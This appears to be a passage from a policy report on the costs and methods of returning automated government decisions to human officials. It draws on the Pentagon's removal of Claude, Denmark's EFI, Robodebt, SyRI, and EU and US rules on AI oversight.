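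Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, set out the details in a memo of 6 March. According to CBS News, the memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, and gave contractors 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products in their defence work. Only Davies could grant exemptions. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) adds that she would consider them only in rare cases, for critical national security work with no viable alternative.

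Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August and Davies's 180 days on 2 September. Breaking Defense (2026) obtained a second, almost identical memo, dated 2 April, that restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to 29 September. The second memo also dropped the description of Anthropic as an "unacceptable supply chain risk".

#### Recertification and work by hand

In March, a contractor told Reuters, in a story carried by Military Times, that it could take months to recertify Pentagon systems that ran on Anthropic's products. Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

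Some of the lost work did not appear in any contract. Developers had used Claude to build agents that searched large amounts of data, and moving to another company's model meant losing them. Palantir's Maven, the military's targeting and intelligence platform, relied on prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. One official said that in the meantime staff were doing some jobs by hand in programs such as Microsoft Excel, including searching large datasets, which Claude used to do.

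Some staff also delayed because they considered Claude better than its competitors or expected the two sides to settle. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly, hoping for an agreement before the deadline. Contractors had to choose between moving fully to another supplier and removing Claude in a way that let them restore it quickly. A legislature that orders a reversal should expect the same behaviour if officials think the next election or court ruling might undo it.

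#### Ninety per cent, then all of it

By September Michael was saying that about 90% of the work had moved. He said all Maven work had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether.

Several people familiar with the matter gave the BBC a different account. They said that the week before the announcement, the department was still using Claude for research, intelligence and operations against Iran, and that Claude was embedded in Maven. MyJoyOnline carries the BBC's report as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

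Both accounts are open to doubt. Michael was responsible for the removal and had reason to describe it as quick and smooth. The BBC's sources included former officials and contractors, whose knowledge may have been out of date. Michael and the BBC's sources could also be describing different things, because Palantir might have replaced Claude inside Maven by the summer while analysts continued to put Maven's data into Claude elsewhere. Congress could settle the question by asking for the date of Maven's last request to an Anthropic model.

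Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed these systems are "not just plug and play". The FBI's chief AI officer had used almost the same words to claim the opposite about her bureau's designs. The FBI may have designed its systems better, but it had only said it expected to be able to make a swap like the one Kahn was describing, which had already happened.

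The legal dispute continues. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* reports that a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August over the wider federal restrictions, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government asked the full appeals court on 18 November not to rehear the case. Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it.

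Michael's latest reported description of the removal is narrower than the October announcement. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a secondhand account, reports that he was asked on television on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He said it was not using Claude for war, for supply-chain activities or for the things Anthropic refuses to do. That answer does not rule out other uses, though he may just have been speaking loosely.

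#### Time, money and rivals

The removal took a little over seven months, if the October announcement is accurate. That was about five weeks, or roughly a fifth, longer than Hegseth's original deadline allowed, but about five months shorter than the low end of Saunders's estimate. Saunders was describing the certification of a single replacement system, and the Pentagon may have sped up its approvals or granted exemptions that it hasn't disclosed. Still, a legislature that is told a change will take 18 months should ask how long it would take if the minister in charge badly wanted it.

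No one has published the total cost, and contractors bore some of it.

No one has shown that Iran or another rival gained from Claude's removal. The Pentagon kept using Claude through much of the war, so the removal barely tested how it would fight without it. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials told the appeals court in October that excluding Anthropic could limit the government's access to advanced AI while it competes with China. They pointed to Claude Mythos, which the Pentagon still wants for its cybersecurity skill. If the replacements were worse at finding software flaws, hackers would gain, so the government can fall behind its adversaries even when it only switches AI suppliers.

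Accounts differ on whether the replacements are worse. Michael told Vincent and other reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster. In March, a contractor had complained to Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Neither offered test results, and the models may have improved between March and September.

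#### The part of the cost that a swap leaves out

When the Pentagon replaced one AI company with others, it had to end contracts, rebuild workflows and put up with slower work in the meantime, as it would in a reversal. But it didn't have to hire or train people to make the decisions that the software had prepared. Its running costs also didn't rise much, because it paid the new companies instead of the old one.

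In a real reversal, those omitted costs could be the largest. If each of ten targeting cells needed 100 more officers and analysts at $150,000 a year each, the extra staff would cost $150 million a year.

The searches done in Excel come closest to a reversal, but they are a poor guide to its cost. People did the work by hand because a tool was no longer available, apparently without extra staff or any reorganisation of the work. An agency that had prepared for the change would waste less time.

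Michael drew a different lesson, that the Pentagon should never have depended on one model. Using several suppliers reduces the danger of one withdrawing its product or falling behind, but it doesn't preserve the skills of the people who did the work before the models arrived. Denmark lost the staff its software was meant to replace before the software worked.

### Denmark's debt collection system

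In 2005 Denmark moved the collection of unpaid taxes, fines and other public debts from its municipalities to the national tax agency. The agency planned a computer system, EFI, to automate most of the work, including calculating how much to deduct from a debtor's wages. Managers expected to need far fewer people with EFI, and they cut staff before it was ready.

EFI started in 2013, years late. It took in debts from hundreds of public bodies that recorded dates and amounts differently, and it could not reliably identify which debts were too old to enforce. Government lawyers concluded that it had collected money unlawfully. The tax minister shut it down in September 2015.

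EFI, Denmark's automated debt collection system, followed fixed rules and involved no AI, but its failure was still very hard to reverse. Too few staff remained to collect the debts by hand, and they couldn't trust the records, so they had to check that each debt was valid before pursuing it. Denmark had spent roughly DKK 700 million (about $100 million) on EFI. It then hired hundreds of new collectors and built another system on commercial software, moving the debts across in stages over several years. Manual collection was a stopgap until the new system took over, so the reversal amounted to a slow and expensive change of supplier.

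Uncollected public debt rose from less than DKK 80 billion around the time of the shutdown to well over DKK 100 billion within four years. The damage was smaller than the increase, because some of the increase was interest and many of the debtors could never have paid. But for several years the state was unlikely to pursue people who could pay and preferred not to, and some debts expired in that time.

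Of the cases here, rivals most plausibly gained from the shutdown of Denmark's EFI, because the state could no longer use the software to collect lawfully and could not collect quickly without it. If Denmark had kept its collectors until EFI worked, it would have lost only a computer system and some time in the shutdown.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded repayment from people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. It too used a simple rule, dividing a person's yearly income by 26 to estimate their earnings each fortnight.

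A student who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half had a yearly income of A$26,000. The software averaged this to A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the fortnights when she had no job and correctly claimed a benefit. It then treated part of the benefit as a debt, and she had to find old payslips to disprove the debt.

Officials examined about 20,000 such discrepancies a year before the scheme, while the software handled about 20,000 a week at the scheme's height. The increase came from skipping the step that made a debt lawful, in which an official obtained evidence from the employer.

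In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averaged income to calculate debts, shortly before it conceded in a court case that one such debt was invalid. It later repaid or cancelled about A$1.8 billion in debts for more than 400,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission estimated that the scheme had cost the government about A$565 million after savings. That figure leaves out the distress and the deaths by suicide that families linked to the scheme. In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

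Almost all of that cost came from the automation itself. Ending it meant officials had to look for payslips or bank statements before claiming that someone owed money, so they could pursue fewer cases. Then, in December 2020, Australia changed how claimants report their earnings and began using employers' payroll data to help them fill in the figures. That removed much of the uncertainty that averaging was supposed to resolve. Australia dropped one bad decision rule but kept the data matching, which computers do well.

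There is no sign that organised fraudsters benefited. The people Robodebt pursued had claimed under their own names, and many of them owed nothing.

### SyRI and the British visa tool

The Dutch government used the SyRI system to look for people likely to commit benefit or tax fraud. It combined records from different public bodies, including those on work, housing, debts and benefits, and flagged addresses for investigation. Authorities used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because nobody outside the government could check how it assessed risk. The government did not appeal and stopped using the system.

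It is unclear whether SyRI counts as AI. The state told the court that SyRI compared data with fixed indicators and did not learn from past cases. The judges couldn't verify this because the state kept the model secret.

Nothing directly replaced SyRI. Local investigators kept doing their ordinary checks throughout, so the switching cost was close to zero. The lag penalty was probably tiny too, because the Dutch press reported in 2019 that SyRI had not uncovered any new fraud. A later law gave Dutch authorities new powers to combine data against organised crime, and critics saw it as a way to bring back something similar.

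From 2015, Britain's Home Office used software to sort visa applicants into green, amber and red groups. Officials looked harder at those in red, and nationality was one factor that could put people there. Campaigners argued that this created a feedback loop in which closer scrutiny of people from one country led to more refusals, which then counted as evidence that the country was risky. The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a court could rule on a legal challenge to it.

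Officials then sorted applications using information about the applicant other than nationality. They had always made the final decision on each visa, so the Home Office did not have to hire a new workforce. The Home Office later introduced different software to sort applications by complexity. Pandemic travel restrictions also made the change easier by greatly reducing the number of applications. The lack of a visible backlog or a rise in false applications in late 2020 is therefore only weak evidence that the change would have been easy in a normal year.

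| Case | Rules or AI | What replaced it | Time | Money | Did a rival gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude at the Pentagon | AI | Models from OpenAI, xAI and others | About seven months | No published total | No evidence of it |
| EFI, Denmark | Rules | Collection by hand, then new software | Several years | Roughly DKK 700 million spent on EFI, plus its replacement and lost collections | Probably, debtors who could have paid |
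| Robodebt, Australia | Rules | Officials checking evidence, then better payroll data | Averaging stopped at once, refunds took more than a year | A$565 million net loss by 2023, mostly not a cost of reversal | No evidence of it |
| SyRI, Netherlands | Probably rules | Ordinary local investigations | Immediate | No published total | No evidence of it |
| Visa sorting, Britain | Rules | Officials sorting without nationality, then new software | Days | No published total | No evidence of it |

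These five cases suggest that more sophisticated software isn't always harder to remove, though they are too few to establish a general rule. The most expensive removal involved a system of simple rules at an agency that had lost its collectors. SyRI and the visa tool were easy to withdraw because officials were still doing the work around them.

### Systems that governments cancelled

A larger collection of cases gives a similar but misleading impression. *Automating Public Services*, a 2022 study by Joanna Redden and colleagues at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab, examined 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. The systems did work such as detecting benefit fraud, identifying children at risk, predicting crime, recognising faces and assessing immigrants.

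Agencies most often gave up a system because they doubted it worked. Lawsuits, critical journalism and public protest also contributed, often in combination. The study is good evidence that governments can stop using automated systems.

The study is much weaker evidence that stopping an automated system is easy. A system that doesn't work is easy to give up because the agency loses little without it. Many of the cancelled systems were also pilots or only a few years old, and the people who had done the job before were often still there. A successful system that had run for 20 years would be much less likely to appear in the study and much harder to replace.

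An invented example shows how large this bias could be. Suppose governments run 100 pilots that would each cost $1 million to end, and 100 established systems that would each cost $50 million to end. They cancel 30 of the pilots and three of the established systems. A researcher who studied the 33 cancellations would find an average cost of about $5.5 million, while the average for all 200 systems is $25.5 million.

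The study also can't show what share of automated systems governments cancel, because nobody knows how many there were in total. Some cancellations weren't reversals, because the agency stopped doing the task or bought a different program.

### After the caseworkers have left

A reversal that would be cheap one year can be expensive ten years later, even if the software never changes. Suppose the imaginary disability agency moved its 200 caseworkers to other jobs when it automated their work, and 15% of them left each year. Hiring and training a replacement costs $60,000, and in the first year a new caseworker decides half as many claims as an experienced one.

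| Years since automation | Former caseworkers still at the agency | People to hire | Cost of hiring and training | Undecided claims after the first year of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 30 | $1.8 million | 7,500 |
| 5 | 89 | 111 | $6.7 million | About 28,000 |
| 10 | 39 | 161 | $9.7 million | About 40,000 |

The cost of hiring rises more than fivefold, but the backlog matters more. If the agency reversed automation after ten years, it would leave about two in five claims undecided in the first year. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that people who last judged a claim ten years ago can work at full speed and can each train four new colleagues without deciding fewer claims.

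These figures also assume that Congress or parliament pays for the new staff, but many American agencies have faced cuts instead. On 21 October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop, meaning a person who supervises what an AI system does, was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

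Rojas was describing domestic pressure. He blamed the lack of human review on cuts to staff and contract support, and mentioned China and Russia as a reason to regulate AI. He would let agents work without a person only with minimal privileges and on networks that the agency had analysed and continued to monitor.

Rojas is one official, and he was speaking about IT and security work, so his remark doesn't show that the department has lost the people who decide on farm payments. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, argued at the same event for keeping people in the loop. But the sequence Rojas described could occur in any agency. A government cuts staff, then uses software because it lacks staff, and after a few years human review has become impractical. A minister can then truthfully say that the agency has no alternative, even though she or a predecessor created the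 problem. The IRS may be following the same sequence, since GAO found that it was losing auditors as it added AI.

The Department of Agriculture could hire reviewers if Congress paid for them, although it would have to wait while they learned the work.

Cuts are hard to undo partly because new staff take time to train. Congress can restore a budget in a year, but if it takes three years to train a good examiner, the agency will still lack experienced examiners after the money arrives. It may also struggle to attract applicants if people expect software to replace them again. A government that wants to save money through automation now and keep the option to reverse it later is relying on people it has given reason to leave.

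A temporary shortage can therefore have permanent effects. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) reaches a related conclusion with a formal model. In the model, a later government inherits AI procedures adopted under temporary pressure and undoes only some of them, because beyond a certain point further changes no longer seem worthwhile.

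## How to return decisions to people without losing ground to rivals

An agency that wants to reverse automation without helping its rivals starts by listing its tasks and marking those that face competitive pressure. It keeps those tasks automated under human authority, returns the rest to people in stages, and then tests whether officials are really making the decisions.

### Listing the tasks

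For the imaginary disability agency, "processing claims" is too broad to be useful, because it covers at least six tasks with different rivals.

| Task | Who gains if it slows down | Who does it after the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Checking identity | Fraud rings | Software |
| Holding payments after a suspicious change of bank details | Identity thieves | Software holds, an official releases |
| Comparing reported wages with payroll records | Claimants who hide wages | Software compares, an official decides what a mismatch means |
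| Fetching medical records | Nobody obvious | Software, because it takes no judgement |
| Judging how disabled someone is | Nobody obvious | A caseworker |
| Demanding repayment | Nobody obvious, if the debt is on record | A caseworker |

An agency that wants to keep its software has a reason to define exposed tasks broadly. It could, for example, count deciding whether a man exaggerates his back pain as "fraud prevention", even though the legislature wanted people to make that judgement. An outside auditor should therefore review the list of exposed tasks, and each listing should expire after about three years unless the agency justifies it again.

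Software can also influence a decision it no longer makes. If a caseworker sees a fraud score of 87 out of 100 next to a medical file, she will probably read the file with suspicion. She only needs to know whether the identity check succeeded.

### Authority over exposed tasks

A disability agency can set limits for its software in advance. It could let the software hold a suspicious payment for three days but never cancel one. A named manager would answer for the software's mistakes and could switch it off. Staff would also check a random sample of the payments the software let through.

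US rules treat automatic safety mechanisms similarly. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) accepts that a person can't approve an action that has to happen immediately, but still requires agencies to work out who oversees the mechanism and who is accountable for it. The decision to use nuclear weapons is an exception, because people should make it even when they have only minutes.

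### How many caseworkers a real review takes

Suppose a disability claim takes three hours to decide properly. The caseworker spends an hour reading the medical file, an hour questioning the claimant or her doctor, and an hour weighing the evidence and writing down her reasons. After leave, training and meetings, she has about 1,500 hours a year for claims. The number of caseworkers the agency needs is

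claims per year × hours per claim / 1,500

For 100,000 claims, that is 200 people. With fewer staff, each claim gets less time.

| Caseworkers | Claims per caseworker per year | Time per claim | What she has time to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 500 | 3 hours | Read the file, ask questions and write reasons |
| 100 | 1,000 | 90 minutes | Read the file and make a phone call |
| 67 | About 1,500 | 1 hour | Read the file |
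| 20 | 5,000 | 18 minutes | Read a summary written by software |

A caseworker with more than about 1,500 claims a year can't read every file, so she signs off on some without reading them. An agency with 200 caseworkers would reach that point at 300,000 claims a year. Reviews get worse well before then, because a caseworker with 90 minutes per claim can rarely look for evidence missing from the file. A real agency should find its own figures by timing experienced staff as they decide a random sample of claims without the software.

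A legislature could cap caseloads by law, for example at 600 claims per caseworker. Without a cap, managers will be tempted to handle a surge by shortening reviews, which outsiders can't see. A cap would lengthen the queue instead, which is at least visible but hurts claimants. To reduce that harm, the agency could make provisional payments to people who have passed the identity check and waited more than a few weeks.

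### Returning decisions in stages

If the agency reverses automation after five years, it still has 89 of its former caseworkers and must hire 111. Returning every claim to caseworkers at once would leave about 28,000 undecided after the first year. The agency can avoid that backlog by leaving some claims with the software for a year.

The 89 experienced caseworkers can decide 44,500 claims in the first year. If they give up 4,500 of those, they have 13,500 hours for training, or about 120 hours for each new colleague. The new staff work at half speed and decide 27,750 claims. Together, they can decide 67,750.

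Wrong refusals do the most harm, so the agency should start with claims the software would refuse. If there are 40,000 of these, officials can decide all of them and 27,750 that the software would approve, while the software approves the other 32,250. The agency should mix the officials' files and hide the software's answers, because officials who received only likely refusals would know what the software had recommended. In the second year, if nobody has left, 200 trained caseworkers can decide every claim.

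A legislature with less money could have officials decide only the 40,000 likely refusals, with 10,000 likely approvals mixed in. The agency would then need 100 caseworkers instead of 200. But half of all claims would remain automated, and staff would have to check samples of those for people who had received too little or should have received nothing.

The agency should keep running the software in the background during each stage, without showing its answers to caseworkers. That adds to the switching cost, but it lets the agency compare the software's decisions with the caseworkers' and return to automation if the reversal fails. The agency should also decide beforehand what would make it pause the reversal, such as a ten-week queue or an extra $1 million in fraud.

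Where the lag penalty is uncertain, returning decisions to people in one region first can also help to measure it. A tax agency could let officials in one province choose whom to audit and see whether revenue falls. Steady revenue in the first year would be only weak evidence that the penalty is small, because evaders may take longer than a year to notice and adapt.

### Checking whether officials really decide

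The override rate, which is how often officials depart from the software's answer, proves little by itself. If they never override a correct answer, it equals

software's error rate × share of errors that officials catch

Two offices can have the same override rate even though only one of them reviews its claims properly:

| | Careful office | Signing office |
|---|---|---|
| Software's error rate | 2% | 18% |
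| Share of errors officials catch | 90% | 10% |
| Override rate | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Wrong decisions left per 100,000 claims | 200 | 16,200 |
| Typical time per claim | 150 minutes | 6 minutes |

An agency can check whether officials are actually reviewing claims by measuring how long they spend on each one. Nobody can read an hour's worth of medical records in six minutes. But an official can leave a file open without reading it, so the agency should also check which documents she opened and whether hard claims took her longer than easy ones.

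The planted-error test provides the best evidence. If the agency planted 200 invented claims containing mistakes and officials caught the mistakes in 20, it would know they catch about 10% of such errors, give or take four percentage points. Nobody loses a benefit because of the test, since the claimants are invented.

A high override rate doesn't prove good judgement, because officials can replace correct answers with their own prejudices. An independent panel should decide a sample of the disputed claims. If officials miss many planted errors, the agency can give one group twice as long per claim. If that group catches more errors, the others need more time. If it doesn't, officials may lack training or fear trouble for disagreeing with the software.

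### Keeping fallback capacity

Agencies that keep a function automated should still be able to do the work without the software. The disability agency could send a random 10% of its claims to caseworkers who decide them unaided. This would take the equivalent of 20 full-time caseworkers and cost about $2 million a year. The agency could also use their decisions to measure how often the software was wrong.

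It would be better to divide this work among 60 people who each spend a third of their time on it. The wages are the same, though training costs more. In an outage, all 60 could work on claims full-time and handle 30% of the normal caseload instead of 10%.

Staff also need to practise without the system. Twice a year, the agency could switch it off for a day and count how many claims people decide. This might reveal, for example, that the only list of doctors' phone numbers is inside the system. For exposed tasks, people can't match the software's speed, so they should practise choosing what to do first, such as which payments to hold.

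The agency should get a full copy of its records every month in a format that other programs can read, and check that it can restore them. The copy has to include the evidence and reasons for each decision. If it contained only scores, caseworkers would have to investigate every claim again.

If the contract makes the identity check, the document search and the recommendation separate components, the agency can remove the recommendation and keep the other two. The Office of Management and Budget tells US agencies to keep the rights to their data, including improvements such as cleaning and labelling, and advises them to consider terms that prevent dependence on one vendor. Its companion procurement rules require contracts that let agencies regularly monitor and evaluate the AI, according to the law firm Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*.

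### Where European law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight, testing and record-keeping for a list of high-risk uses. The list includes software that assesses eligibility for public benefits or examines visa applications. Another item, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers AI that helps judges research the facts and apply the law to them. The list does not include ordinary building and trading permits.

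Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whichever organisation uses it. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou explains in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that the Act still covers a system also used for policing.

It is less clear whether tax systems count as high-risk. Recital 59, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says AI used for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement AI. A recital helps courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, and this one addresses only the law enforcement category. A tax office that pays childcare benefits could still be running a high-risk system, because the high-risk list covers benefits separately.

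In *Error 404*, Hadwick (2023) criticised a similar recital in the draft Act, arguing that the administrative and law enforcement purposes of tax work are too entangled to separate. For example, an audit can begin as a routine check and end in a prosecution.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems in use before those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A ministry that installs benefit software in November 2027 could have 32 months longer to comply than one that waits until December.

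Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly significant. Having a person sign off on a decision doesn't necessarily avoid this rule. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

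Under the GDPR, a national law can authorise fully automated decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. Article 23 also lets governments restrict the right not to be subject to such decisions in order to protect national security, defence or important public interests, including taxation and social security. Any restriction must be necessary and proportionate, so a parliament has a good opportunity to ask which rival would exploit a human decision. Rizzo and Hassan (2024) treat the GDPR and the AI Act together as the EU's framework for managing the risks of AI in tax administration.

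The GDPR also covers simple rule-based software like that behind Robodebt and EFI. Neither the AI Act nor the US rules count such software as AI, so a reversal law that used either definition would not cover it.

### The American deadline

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget gave federal agencies until 3 April 2026 to apply minimum safeguards to high-impact AI, including testing, human oversight and, where appropriate, appeals. Agencies had to "safely discontinue" any use that didn't comply by then. Small, temporary pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would make people less safe or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency that has cut its caseworkers could argue for a waiver because nobody is left to do the work.

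The Department of Homeland Security, which has more than 50 high-impact uses, updated its public inventory months after the deadline. It had retired four tools, including software that had screened résumés for its deportation agency since January. FedScoop reports no official reason for the retirements.

Agencies exempted other tools from the safeguards by reclassifying them. Customs and Border Protection removed the high-impact label from an identity app for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted its earlier entries on risk management. The deportation agency reclassified its licence-plate reader as a pilot, though the tool had been operational since September 2025. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said that a system's file contains less information when the department lowers its assessment of the system's risk.

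The rules require agencies to publish a justification whenever they decide that a presumed high-impact use isn't high-impact, so the entry for the travellers' app appears not to comply. But the department became more open about some tools and moved an airport screening tool into the high-impact category. It did not argue, for any of the changes FedScoop describes, that a rival would exploit slower decisions.

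### Do the exemptions reveal competitive pressure?

In Europe, these exemptions reflect a dispute over whether the EU or national governments control security policy, not over how fast officials can decide. An agency therefore can't rely on them as proof that security work has to stay automated. The AI Act bases its military exclusion partly on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to the member states. Vogiatzoglou describes how the Court of Justice long read security exceptions narrowly while governments tried to widen them. In 2021 the governments proposed a broad exception for a privacy regulation, and almost the same words ended up in the AI Act.

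The European Union says the high-risk rules were delayed because technical standards and national supervisors weren't ready in time. Tax offices may have influenced the tax recital. Hadwick says they use AI more than any other public bodies in the EU, with at least 70 systems in 18 countries. That gave them a reason to lobby, but it doesn't show that they did.

Competitive pressure does not fully explain which government uses of AI are exempt from safeguards. Governments may plausibly guard their military and intelligence powers because they have rivals, but if competition determined the exemptions, they would also cover civilian agencies' tasks that are exposed to it, and they mostly don't. The American rules presume that detecting benefit fraud is high-impact, and therefore subject to the safeguards, although fraud rings would gain if detection slowed down. The rules exempt intelligence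 agencies even when those agencies use AI to decide promotions.

The American waiver is a better model for handling real competitive pressure. It requires a written risk assessment of the particular system, a report to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days, and a new certification every year. A legislature could adopt that procedure and require the agency to name the rival and estimate the harm from falling behind, in closed session if necessary.

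### When a whole agency is exempt

The US rules presume that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for decisions on federal hiring, pay or promotion. If software rates an employee of the Department of Agriculture too low for promotion, the department should offer her a human review. The Central Intelligence Agency doesn't have to do this for an analyst in the same position, because the rules only encourage intelligence agencies to follow the safeguards.

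A foreign state gains nothing when an analyst's promotion takes longer to decide, but it could gain if software decided badly, because the analyst might resign or become easier to recruit as a spy. Payroll software can do serious damage too. Canada's Phoenix system, introduced in 2016 after the government had cut pay advisers, paid tens of thousands of public servants too much, too little or nothing.

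An intelligence agency's payroll contains the names of undercover officers, which is a good reason to use reviewers with security clearance but doesn't justify having no reviewers.

American law already separates payroll systems from intelligence systems. *National security system*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, says a system can qualify because it is critical to a military or intelligence mission, unless it does routine work such as payroll, finance, logistics or personnel management. That exclusion doesn't apply to systems that qualify in other ways, such as by holding classified information. An agency could therefore bring its payroll system back under the exemption for national security systems by classifying its staff list.

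The European wording leaves a similar gap, because a defence ministry could argue that paying soldiers is a defence purpose. A legislature can close both gaps by exempting named tasks, such as blocking intrusions into an intelligence agency's network or routing ammunition in wartime, and applying the ordinary rules to everything else an agency does.
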